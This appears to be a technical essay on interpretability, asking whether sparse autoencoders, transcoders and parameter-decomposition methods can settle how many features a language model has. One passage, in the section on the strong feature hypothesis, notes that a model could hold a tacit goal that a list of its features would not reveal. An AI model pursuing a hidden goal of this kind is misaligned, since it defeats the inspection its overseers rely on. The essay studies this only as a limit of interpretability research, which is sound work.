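$$E(n) = \frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\, d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

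The approximation holds for large *n*. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero, however many latents are used.

If two neighbouring latents may fire together, they can in principle rebuild every point exactly once *n* is at least 3. Extra latents still help, because the average L1 is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} \approx 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

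| Latents | Error with one active | L1 with two active | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.073 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.017 | 1.017 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0.97 |

The number of latents therefore measures how finely the SAE divides the circle. Merging latents whose directions have a cosine above the usual threshold of 0.7 gives an odd result here. Seven latents count as seven features, because neighbours have a cosine of only 0.62. With eight latents, the cosine rises to 0.71, and a chain of matches joins them all into one feature.

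Trained SAEs tile a circle in roughly this way. When Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on an artificial circle, the sparsity loss was 1.93 with two latents and about 1.27 with ten. The ten latents spread around the circle, with no natural choice of directions.

### When latents pile up on a few features

A large SAE could spend many of its latents on finer tilings of common features and miss rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyse this possibility in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface. They treat training as the problem of dividing *N* latents among features so as to minimise

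$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* occurs and *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) is the loss on it when it has *n*ᵢ latents. A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, *N* latents would cover the *N* most common ones. On a manifold, the loss can keep falling as the SAE adds latents.

Suppose that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on every feature falls as *n*^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

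$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is less than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents as the SAE grows, and the number of features found grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would find only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were single directions, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

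A circle is unlikely to cause this, because its β is 2, meaning that the avoidable part of its loss falls as 1/*n*². Shapes with more dimensions need far more latents for the same resolution. For the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

However, those points all lay at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because each latent has a fixed threshold. A threshold that picks out a narrow arc at one distance picks out a wider arc farther away and nothing near the centre. Real features also vary in strength. The radius of the weekday circle, for example, grows with intensity. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably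 the strongest argument against a pile-up. But they ran the test on SAEs with fixed thresholds, so the result may not apply to TopK SAEs, which choose latents by rank.

They also looked for the crowding that fine tiling would cause. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined had a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE where they checked these latents, the neighbours were all dead. An SAE for an image model had many more such pairs, but these could be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs have this problem.

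### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed example of tiling in a large model comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of these latents responded to the character count. Each fired over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two fired at once. The ranges widened as the line got longer.

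They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents rebuilt the curve well, with slight kinks near each decoder direction. We could therefore report 150 values, ten latents, six dimensions or one curve.

The model stores the character count along a curve, although a linear probe could predict the count with an *R*² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. A researcher who saw only the probe's result could wrongly infer a single "character count" direction. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let the model keep 150 positions apart without using very long vectors. The extra dimensions also let the model compare two quantities. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count to line up with a similar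 curve for the line width, offset by a few characters, so the match is strongest just before the line is full.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the vector with its average for a different count. This changed the model's prediction about where to break the line. Removing the six-dimensional part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

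The latents and the curve both describe the computation correctly, but the latents require a long list of interactions to describe what is a single rotation of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax". However, they found the latents before the curve, and had made little progress with probes alone.

The number of latents was also steadier than the circle calculation would suggest. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line provides a fixed point. The latents did split somewhat by line width. Three covered about 20 to 45 characters, with one active at all widths, one mostly on long lines and one mostly near the end of a line. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also describes SAE latents in open models that each respond to a limited range of positions.

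### Grouping the pieces

If one feature can be spread over many latents, counting features requires a way to group those latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the whole manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that work as coordinates, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each cover a part.

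None of the five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B compactly captured the shapes that represent properties such as years, colours and temperature. The SAEs used many more latents than each shape had dimensions, and the latents' ranges partly overlapped. For years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so fired once every ten years. Two latents for the same curve can therefore fire on quite different years, and a latent need not cover one unbroken stretch.

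This is a problem for clustering by direction, because latents that serve as coordinates may be perpendicular, and latents on distant parts of a curve may point in dissimilar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and compared several measures of similarity. The cosine similarity of decoder directions did not recover the three groups, which may help explain why the earlier search found so few circles.

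Measures based on which latents fire together worked better. One of them, an Ising model, assigns each pair of latents a coupling after accounting for how often each fires and for their links to other latents. Coordinates tend to fire together and have positive couplings, while tiles of the same curve tend not to fire together and have strongly negative ones. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to one feature. This test covered only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues warn that the grouping is unreliable when latents respond to several things.

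### Continuous, or discrete but very similar?

One objection is that a continuous feature that an SAE cuts into pieces is not really different from a set of very similar discrete features. Computers store activations with finite precision, so every feature takes a finite number of values. Conversely, discrete features in a row look like a curve if they are close enough together.

The objection seems right for the character count. Counts are whole numbers, so the curve strictly has only 150 values, but the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count were typically off by about 5. This suggests that the model's representations of neighbouring counts overlap, and later layers could hardly respond differently to 150 overlapping points than to a continuous curve.

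It is less convincing when the gaps are large compared with the noise. In ordinary text, Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. The two hypotheses then differ on whether a point in the gap represents anything in the network. In Anthropic's update, Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

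Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The representations of late times shifted towards the next day, and those of early times shifted towards the previous day. This favours a continuous circle, but seven discrete features could produce the same shift if "very late on Monday" activated both "Monday" and "Tuesday". If each had a strength of about 0.55, their sum would lie exactly on the circle.

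Other evidence supports a shared arrangement without showing that it is continuous. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes that learned a circular pattern from all but one value, such as six of the seven days, and were accurate on the value left out. This would be possible if the days were seven points evenly spaced around a circle, but not if they were seven unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues moved activation vectors gradually from one day to the next and saw the output probabilities change smoothly. This is weaker evidence, because a network's output probabilities usually change smoothly between any two nearby vectors.

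*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) directly tests whether points between the days correspond to meaningful values, and reports evidence for seven discrete states rather than a continuous ring. This result and the empty gaps in ordinary text make a continuous weekday circle doubtful, but they don't undermine the evidence that the days share a plane and that the models use that plane to calculate.

An effect that only an intermediate point has would be more decisive. Suppose a vector halfway between Monday and Tuesday made the model write about midnight, and no mixture of separate "Monday" and "Tuesday" effects could explain this. The region between the two days would then have its own meaning. If the model instead treated every such vector as an uncertain choice between two days, discrete states would be the better description.

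The SAE's error could also help distinguish seven points from a continuous circle. With seven exact points, it would reach zero at seven latents, while on a circle it would keep falling as 1/*n*². In practice, the activations for each day form a noisy cloud, and extra latents can reduce the error by reconstructing noise. Researchers would therefore need to estimate the noise around each day before drawing conclusions from an error that kept falling.

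## Can the network's weights settle the count?

If an SAE devotes latents to the noise around the weekday circle and no later layer responds to that noise, those latents are features of the activations but not of the model.

Features of the activations give a short description of the vectors at one layer, while features of the model do the same for the computation. If we drew every feature as a point and every influence between features as a line, the features of the model would be the ones that produce the simplest drawing, with few lines and separate clusters for separate jobs. A method that uses only activations can miss these features in four ways.

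### Structure in the data, not in the computation

The simplest case is a pattern that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers. In the data, the pairs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE could still learn latents for stretches of the curve. Text also has many regularities that a network of limited size has not learned to use, but the network's activations will still carry many of them.

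An SAE may also divide a property more finely or coarsely than the network does. It might cut a curve in ten dimensions into 500 pieces, while later layers read only 100 directions, most of them coarse and a few very fine. The activations don't show which stretches of the curve need the finer detail. Composition causes a similar mismatch when an SAE learns a feature for "blue square" but later layers read colour and shape separately.

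The remaining problem comes from how networks compute. Suppose a layer approximates *x*² using three neurons that output ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(*x* − 2). The next layer multiplies these outputs by 1, 2 and 2 and adds the results.

| *x* | Neurons | Sum in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The next layer reads only the direction (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). The perpendicular components are by-products of the calculation. An SAE needs at least three latents to rebuild these vectors exactly. With only one latent and no sparsity penalty, its best decoder direction is about (0.85, 0.50, 0.19). This direction captures 97% of the vectors' total squared length but has a cosine of only 0.74 with the direction the next layer reads. From the SAE's reconstructions, the next layer would receive 1.9, 4.9 and 8.3 instead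 of 1, 4 and 9.

In a real layer, thousands of such calculations could share the same neurons. The by-products would be hard to recognise because they would fire on the same kinds of text as the calculations that produced them, and so might look meaningful.

### Can interventions or human judgement fix this?

Researchers can discard any latent whose ablation or steering leaves the output unchanged. This should remove many patterns that the network ignores. But composed latents and near misses would pass, so the test can reject bad candidates without finding the right ones.

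Another reply is that people may not need to know how the network itself divides its representations into features. Someone who knows that a network represents red things and squares has learned something useful, even if the SAE found "red square" and "red circle" instead of "red".

This defence also works for neurons, which describe the activation vector without error and can be combined to give any direction. If researchers must study the later computation to learn which combinations matter, their main task remains after they decompose the activations. The comparison is a little unfair because a list of latents is much easier to read than a list of neurons. But the objection holds for counting, because the six simple latents for coloured shapes and the nine composed ones are equally easy to read and give different totals.

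### End-to-end SAEs and transcoders

An end-to-end SAE has the same parts as an ordinary one but a different training objective. Researchers insert its reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers, and train the SAE to keep the final output the same, so a latent is useful only if it affects that output. In the *x*² example, a single latent with encoder weights and decoder direction both set to (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) gives the next layer exactly the right sum, whereas an ordinary SAE needs three latents for an exact reconstruction.

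A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active latents, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. It doesn't have to reconstruct the activations of the neurons in between, so it can leave out their by-products. However, each latent is a ReLU of a weighted sum, so a transcoder needs several latents to approximate *x*².

| Possible error | End-to-end SAE | Transcoder |
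|---|---|---|
| Patterns that the network does not use | Reduced | Remains |
| Too fine or too coarse a division | Reduced | Remains |
| Composed latents | Remains | Remains |
| By-products of a calculation | Mostly removed | Partly removed |

Composition still occurs under both changes because a "blue square" latent passes on exactly the right vector, so the output is correct with fewer active latents. For the same reason, latents can still reflect patterns the network doesn't use. If a layer only rotates a plane, and the data happen to lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder can give each stretch of the curve its own latent. An end-to-end SAE isn't rewarded for describing the curve itself, but it can still use the curve to keep fewer latents active. It should divide the curve most finely where the output is most sensitive, but the number of divisions still depends on the SAE's size and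 sparsity.

Training on the output could also produce latents that belong to the replacement and have no counterpart in the original network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders to replace all four MLP layers of a small language model while preserving its final output. In one version, each transcoder received the original network's activations during training. With those inputs, the best set raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations that contained the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each layer.

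### Writing the weights as a sum

The weights carry out the computation, so they seem a natural place to look for the network's own units. Reading them neuron by neuron doesn't work well, because neurons are polysemantic and their contributions change with the context, as Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains. Parameter decomposition instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

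$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the incoming activation vector points along *V*ᶜ and adds that multiple of *U*ᶜ to the output. There can be more terms than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the weights alone cannot determine the count. Researchers therefore also require that the components sum to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. The second requirement makes the count depend on the data, since a component that is not needed on one collection of texts may be essential on another.

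Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, gives each component a full set of weights for the network. Splitting a network into 100 components therefore takes as much memory as 100 copies of it. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, keeps the *k* most important, and trains them to reproduce the network's original output. Researchers must choose *k* in advance, and in toy models APD finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings.

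Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced this with a cheaper method, SPD. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents.
2. For each input, use small trained networks to give every subcomponent *c* a causal importance *g*ᶜ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random mask, *m*ᶜ = *g*ᶜ + (1 − *g*ᶜ)*r*ᶜ, where *r*ᶜ is a random number between 0 and 1.
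4. Run the network with the masked weights and penalise any change in its output.
5. Add a penalty on the importance values, so that the method marks as many subcomponents as possible as unnecessary.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always on. One with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between fully off and fully on, and the output should be right in every case.

This is a stricter test than switching off everything unimportant at once, and it discourages splitting. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector. Two subcomponents can do this, one for each entry. A method biased towards narrow units might instead produce three, each copying the part of the vector along its own direction, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. On the input (1, 0), the first is enough by itself.

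| Subcomponents switched on | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 0° only | (1, 0) |
| 0° and 60° | (1.25, 0.43) |
| 0° and 120° | (1.25, −0.43) |
| All three | (1.5, 0) |

If SPD marks the other two as unimportant, the random masks will partly switch them on and distort the output. The three also add up to 1.5 times the original weights. A transcoder with three similar latents avoids both problems, because its inactive latents stay off and its latents don't have to sum to the layer's weights.

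Splitting a subcomponent into two identical halves doesn't reduce SPD's loss either. The network would need both halves, so the importance penalty would double. In an ordinary SAE, by contrast, two latents at half strength have the same L1 penalty as one at full strength.

### Toy networks with a known count

SPD's creators tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features as a pentagon. Each column of its weight matrix handles one feature, so SPD should find five subcomponents. Of the 20 it had available, 15 shrank to almost nothing. The other five matched the columns with an average cosine similarity of 1.000.

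| Toy network | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 5 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 40 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, plus a copying layer | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, plus a copying layer | 40 + 10 | 40 + 10 |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, input weights | 100 | 100 |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, output weights | Uncertain | 50, used together |

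These are good results, because spare capacity did not inflate the count and most of the expected numbers follow from how the networks work. The copying layer shows a limit, however. It needs two rank-one subcomponents in two dimensions, but any two perpendicular directions work, so the choice of subcomponents is arbitrary even though their number is fixed, as with the axes of the weekday circle. We could also count the pair as a single two-dimensional component, since the network uses both on almost every input.

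The last network computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. SPD divided the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It divided the output weights into 50 subcomponents that work together, which SPD's creators interpret as one component with 50 dimensions. The network therefore has 150 subcomponents, or 101 components under that interpretation.

APD had decomposed the same output weights into about 100 components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes that result to a badly chosen *k*, but also says the researchers were originally unsure which answer to expect. Even in a network this small, they settled part of the true count by comparing decompositions, and one criterion was how cleanly each reconstructed the network's computations.

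SPD also requires choosing a setting, the strength of the importance penalty. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents in the input weights responded to the same input feature. When it was too strong, the output weights split into roughly 100 subcomponents instead of 50. The importance values also fell well below 1 and reconstruction got worse, so a researcher who didn't know the true count would still have some warning.

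### A language model with 67 million parameters

The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), applies the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random masks, it searches for masks that damage the output as much as possible. It also adds a penalty that encourages each subcomponent to be necessary on fewer tokens. If *s* is the number of tokens on which the network needs a subcomponent, this penalty is proportional to

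$$s \log_2(1+s).$$

One subcomponent needed on 100 tokens has a value of 666, while two needed on 50 tokens each total 567. The method therefore favors two narrower subcomponents if they can do the same work separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because a rank-one matrix can hide several mechanisms. If two circuits read from different directions but write to the same one, their matrices sum to one rank-one matrix. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits merge this way into eight matrices. The basic importance penalty does not favor 64 subcomponents over eight, so the preference for 64 has to come from an extra assumption about simplicity. The researchers say they are not confident that their penalty is the best choice.

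VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 were in use at the end, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many are easy to interpret, such as one that responds to the word "it". Others span several of the network's usual parts, such as attention heads. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens, and removing their interaction weakens this behaviour in several heads. Counting heads would therefore suggest several units for what VPD represents as one interacting pair.

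To test for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Reconstruction and sparsity also stayed about the same, so VPD seems to have left the extra capacity unused.

The exact total still depends on a threshold. In this test, a subcomponent had to be active at least once per million tokens to be counted. The figure of 10,000 comes from the same main decomposition but counts any subcomponent whose average importance exceeds one in a million.

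### The same number, but different components

A steady count would be more convincing if every run found the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD from several random seeds. For each subcomponent, they found the highest cosine similarity with any subcomponent from another run, then averaged these values.

| What they compared | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|
| Latents of ordinary transcoders | 0.81 |
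| Latents of transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| VPD write directions (*U*) | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions (*V*) | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the comparison is strict. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their read directions and between their write directions, so a pair with a cosine of 0.7 for each has an overall cosine of only 0.49. But even the read directions alone agree much less than the latents of ordinary transcoders do.

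One explanation, suggested by the copying layer, is that different runs could find the same block of weights but divide it along different axes. If this were the main cause, grouping related subcomponents should greatly improve the match, but when grouped components were compared between models, the figure was only 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, and are unsure how much agreement between seeds should matter. If they are right, the number of components could be a real property of the network even though no particular list of them is.

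The low agreement also weakens one of their checks on splitting, which measures the share of units in a smaller decomposition that have more than one match in a larger one. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, that share was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But if VPD subcomponents seldom match anything in another run, they will seldom match two things, whether or not they have split, so the flat count is better evidence than the low share of multiple matches.

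VPD also falls short of the condition that is supposed to prevent splitting. The KL divergence between the original output and the masked output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want perfect robustness, because a long search can exploit interference that plays almost no part in normal use, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

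The decomposition leaves out some of the model's ability too. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubts that transformers, the type of network used here, are very sparse. If they are not very sparse, a short list of components per token will always omit something.

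### Where the settings come back

Anyone who wants to count whole mechanisms must also decide which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues group them by looking for the shortest description of which ones the network uses. Their formula includes a weight, α, on the complexity of each group. For two equally common subcomponents among *k* groups, merging shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

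where *q* is the share of one subcomponent's uses in which the network also needs the other. With 10,000 groups, an α of 1 merges pairs that occur together more than about 13% of the time. An α of 10 requires about 60%. The researchers did not tune α carefully and mostly studied individual subcomponents, so they avoided the choice without resolving it.

Parameter decomposition also has trouble with circuits that the network uses almost all the time. According to a comment on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, it is unclear whether the method can yet separate two such circuits. The two directions for French that always occur together would also be hard to separate. If the network always needs both, the method can never mark either as unimportant, and different ways of dividing the weights between them may work equally well.

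Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow down the possible decompositions. Their method, ASPD, uses a single sparse encoder whose latents must rebuild an activation vector, as in an SAE. Each latent also switches one rank-one weight component on or off, and the active components must reproduce the output of the matrix under study, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network. A transcoder is a special case in which the encoder direction is also the direction the component reads.

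ASPD works on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and to one matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They tested whether a language model could pick out, from five texts, the one that did not activate a given component. For the Qwen matrix, it succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, where chance was 20%. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, so better settings might narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown that VPD works at this scale.

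ASPD scales better than VPD but is less useful for counting features. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the output survive any combination of ablations, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. That requirement is the main reason to expect VPD's count to stay flat. They also chose the number of components, 6,144 per matrix in GPT-2 Small, and the average number active at once. Because a sparse encoder selects the active components, ASPD's training, like an SAE's, rewards learning composed units and splitting broad ones when spare components are available.

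## Does the right count depend on the purpose?

Researchers must decide how finely to divide a mechanism even when they use methods that work on weights. One response is that no single number of features is correct, and that the best description of a layer depends on what someone wants to do with it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis says that a network's whole computation consists of features, each of which is a direction with one meaning that a person can understand. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. The proposal to make a model safe by listing all of its features requires such a complete description. Smith accepts a weaker version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some properties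 as directions.

Counting simple features requires a rule for which concepts are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, the concepts alone don't determine whether a network should have a direction for each or represent greyhounds as a variation on "dog".

Smith also denies that a longer catalogue is a better explanation. He compares it to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a man with perfect memory sets out to give every whole number its own name. The names may all be correct, but they hide the system that makes arithmetic possible. Nine latents for coloured shapes similarly hide the separate roles of colour and shape. A label can also fail to show what a latent depends on. A latent labelled "Arabic" might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar.

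A system may have knowledge that no feature represents. Suppose a chess program prefers one move after searching 200 moves ahead. Its decision must appear somewhere as a value, but the reason for the decision lies in the whole search, and there may be no direction that represents it. Smith calls such knowledge tacit, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A model could also have a tacit goal, much as many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim. Someone reading a list of the model's features would then not find the goal.

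A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the computation consists of directions, but people can't understand all of them. Current methods probably can't rule this out. Smith thinks the hypothesis is still testable, because a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of independent directions would be evidence against it. His example is the circle of weekdays. The evidence that this circle is continuous is now in doubt, but the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters supports much the same point. Defenders could keep the hypothesis by widening the definition of "feature", but it would then rule out fewer possibilities.

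In a later review of his argument, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, not just possibly wrong. He thinks the field has largely moved away from it and that SAEs are more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

His objections are stronger against a complete catalogue than against counting itself. "Dog" and "greyhound" may be equally good concepts, but a particular network could have a direction for only one of them.

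### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Suppose an image model has to name four types of object: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next combines them to choose a name. The earlier layer also carries weaker cues. A furry surface makes "blue egg" slightly more likely, and a translucent one makes "blue cube" slightly more likely. Researchers study the earlier layer using 20 images.

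| Description of the layer | Entries | What it is good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties, colour and shape | 2 | Explaining how the model chooses a name | Images where fur or translucency decides the answer |
| Four types of object | 4 | Testing the model one case at a time | New combinations, such as a blue cylinder |
| Memorised images | 20 | Checking every known input | Any other image |

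The two-property description is closest to the computation and also predicts the result of an edit. If researchers replace the colour part of a blue egg's activation vector with the colour part of a red cube's vector, the model should answer "red egg". The description fails on a blue object halfway between an egg and a cube, because a translucent surface could then determine the answer.

If the model treats all objects of the same type alike, a researcher who wants to know whether small changes to an image can fool it needs to study only the four types. The two-property description is more useful for predicting how the model will label a new kind of object, such as a blue cylinder. It gives a reason to expect "blue egg" or "blue cube" rather than "red egg", which the list of four types does not.

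The list of 20 images is enough if the model will never see any others. For some knowledge, a list may be the most faithful description. For example, a network has probably memorised celebrities' birth dates one by one, and there is no shorter rule to find.

An SAE could produce all three descriptions in turn as it grows. Suppose the activation vector has an entry of 1 or −1 for colour and another for shape. A third entry is 0.5 for blue eggs and red cubes and −0.5 for the other two types. Two directions, one for colour and one for shape, leave a squared error of 0.25 on every object. Four latents, one per type, leave no error, and only one has to be active at a time. If images of the same type also differ slightly, 20 latents can remove the resulting error. The network's method doesn't change, so the growing count reflects the SAE's size.

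### Networks whose variables we know

In some small networks, one description has much better support than the alternatives. Researchers have trained networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. One well-studied network treats each number as an angle and represents it by sines and cosines, which its MLP layer combines.

The explanation of how the layer combines the sines and cosines has changed. Researchers first checked every possible input and concluded that the layer multiplies them together. A later hypothesis was that it calculates each product as a difference of squares, using the identity (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4 = *xy*. Further work found that the layer approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. All three explanations include the sines and cosines, so there can be good evidence for the variables of a computation while the operation on them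 is still in dispute. However, the clearest cases all come from toy networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

Agreement across models is another reason to think that features are more than a convenience. Separately trained vision networks keep learning curve detectors, and latents from one language model have counterparts in another. We wouldn't expect this if researchers had imposed their own categories. The agreement is weaker evidence for any particular count, because composed latents could recur just as reliably.

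The two sides are partly compatible. A researcher's purpose can decide between two accurate descriptions, such as the two properties and the four types, but it can't make an inaccurate one accurate. If the layer had no direction for colour, the edit that should turn "blue egg" into "red egg" would fail, whatever the researcher's purpose.

### The description with the fewest bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to compare dictionaries without considering their purpose. If you wanted to send a layer's activation vectors to a friend, you could send the SAE's decoder once and then, for each vector, list which latents are active and how strongly. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the dictionary that needs the fewest bits, among those that keep the error below a fixed tolerance.

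For a dictionary of *D* latents, the message for each vector needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Each active latent needs *B* bits for its strength and log₂ *D* bits to say which latent it is. A larger dictionary usually lowers L0 but makes each active latent more expensive to name.

The table applies the formula to a layer of GPT-2 with 7 bits per strength. The last row is for a lookup table with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The message includes all of the neurons, so they need no names.

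| Description | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neurons themselves | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the lookup table, a figure that comes from multiplying *B* by log₂ *D* instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description either way. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two capture all of it. Still, the example shows how MDL differs from sparsity, because the lookup table has the lowest possible L0 but not the shortest description.

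They tested the criterion on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different widths and levels of sparsity to the same reconstruction error, then calculated the description length of each. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which can be part of several digits. Narrower dictionaries had latents for small fragments, and wider ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the data. Strokes are a sensible result, but MNIST is a much simpler test than a language model would be. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on artificial data, in which a bounce in the entropy marked dictionary sizes with the correct number of features.

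Description length also gives a rule for when to split a feature. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can represent them with two latents, or with three that never fire together ("A only", "B only" and "both"). If a latent is simply on or off and fires on a share *p* of inputs, the average cost of sending it is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Inputs with both A and B | L0: two latents | L0: three latents | Bits: two latents | Bits: three latents |
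|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is always lower with three latents. Description length is lower with two unless A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs. Minimum description length (MDL) therefore prevents some of the splitting that sparsity encourages. But the count it gives depends on how often A and B occur together in the data, so the same network could have two features on one collection of text and three on another.

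### Choices that remain

With MDL, we choose between codes instead of asking how many features there are. In the coloured shapes example, if all nine combinations are equally common and we send each latent separately, the six simple latents take 5.51 bits per picture and the nine composed ones take 4.53, so by this measure "blue square" is a better unit than "blue" and "square".

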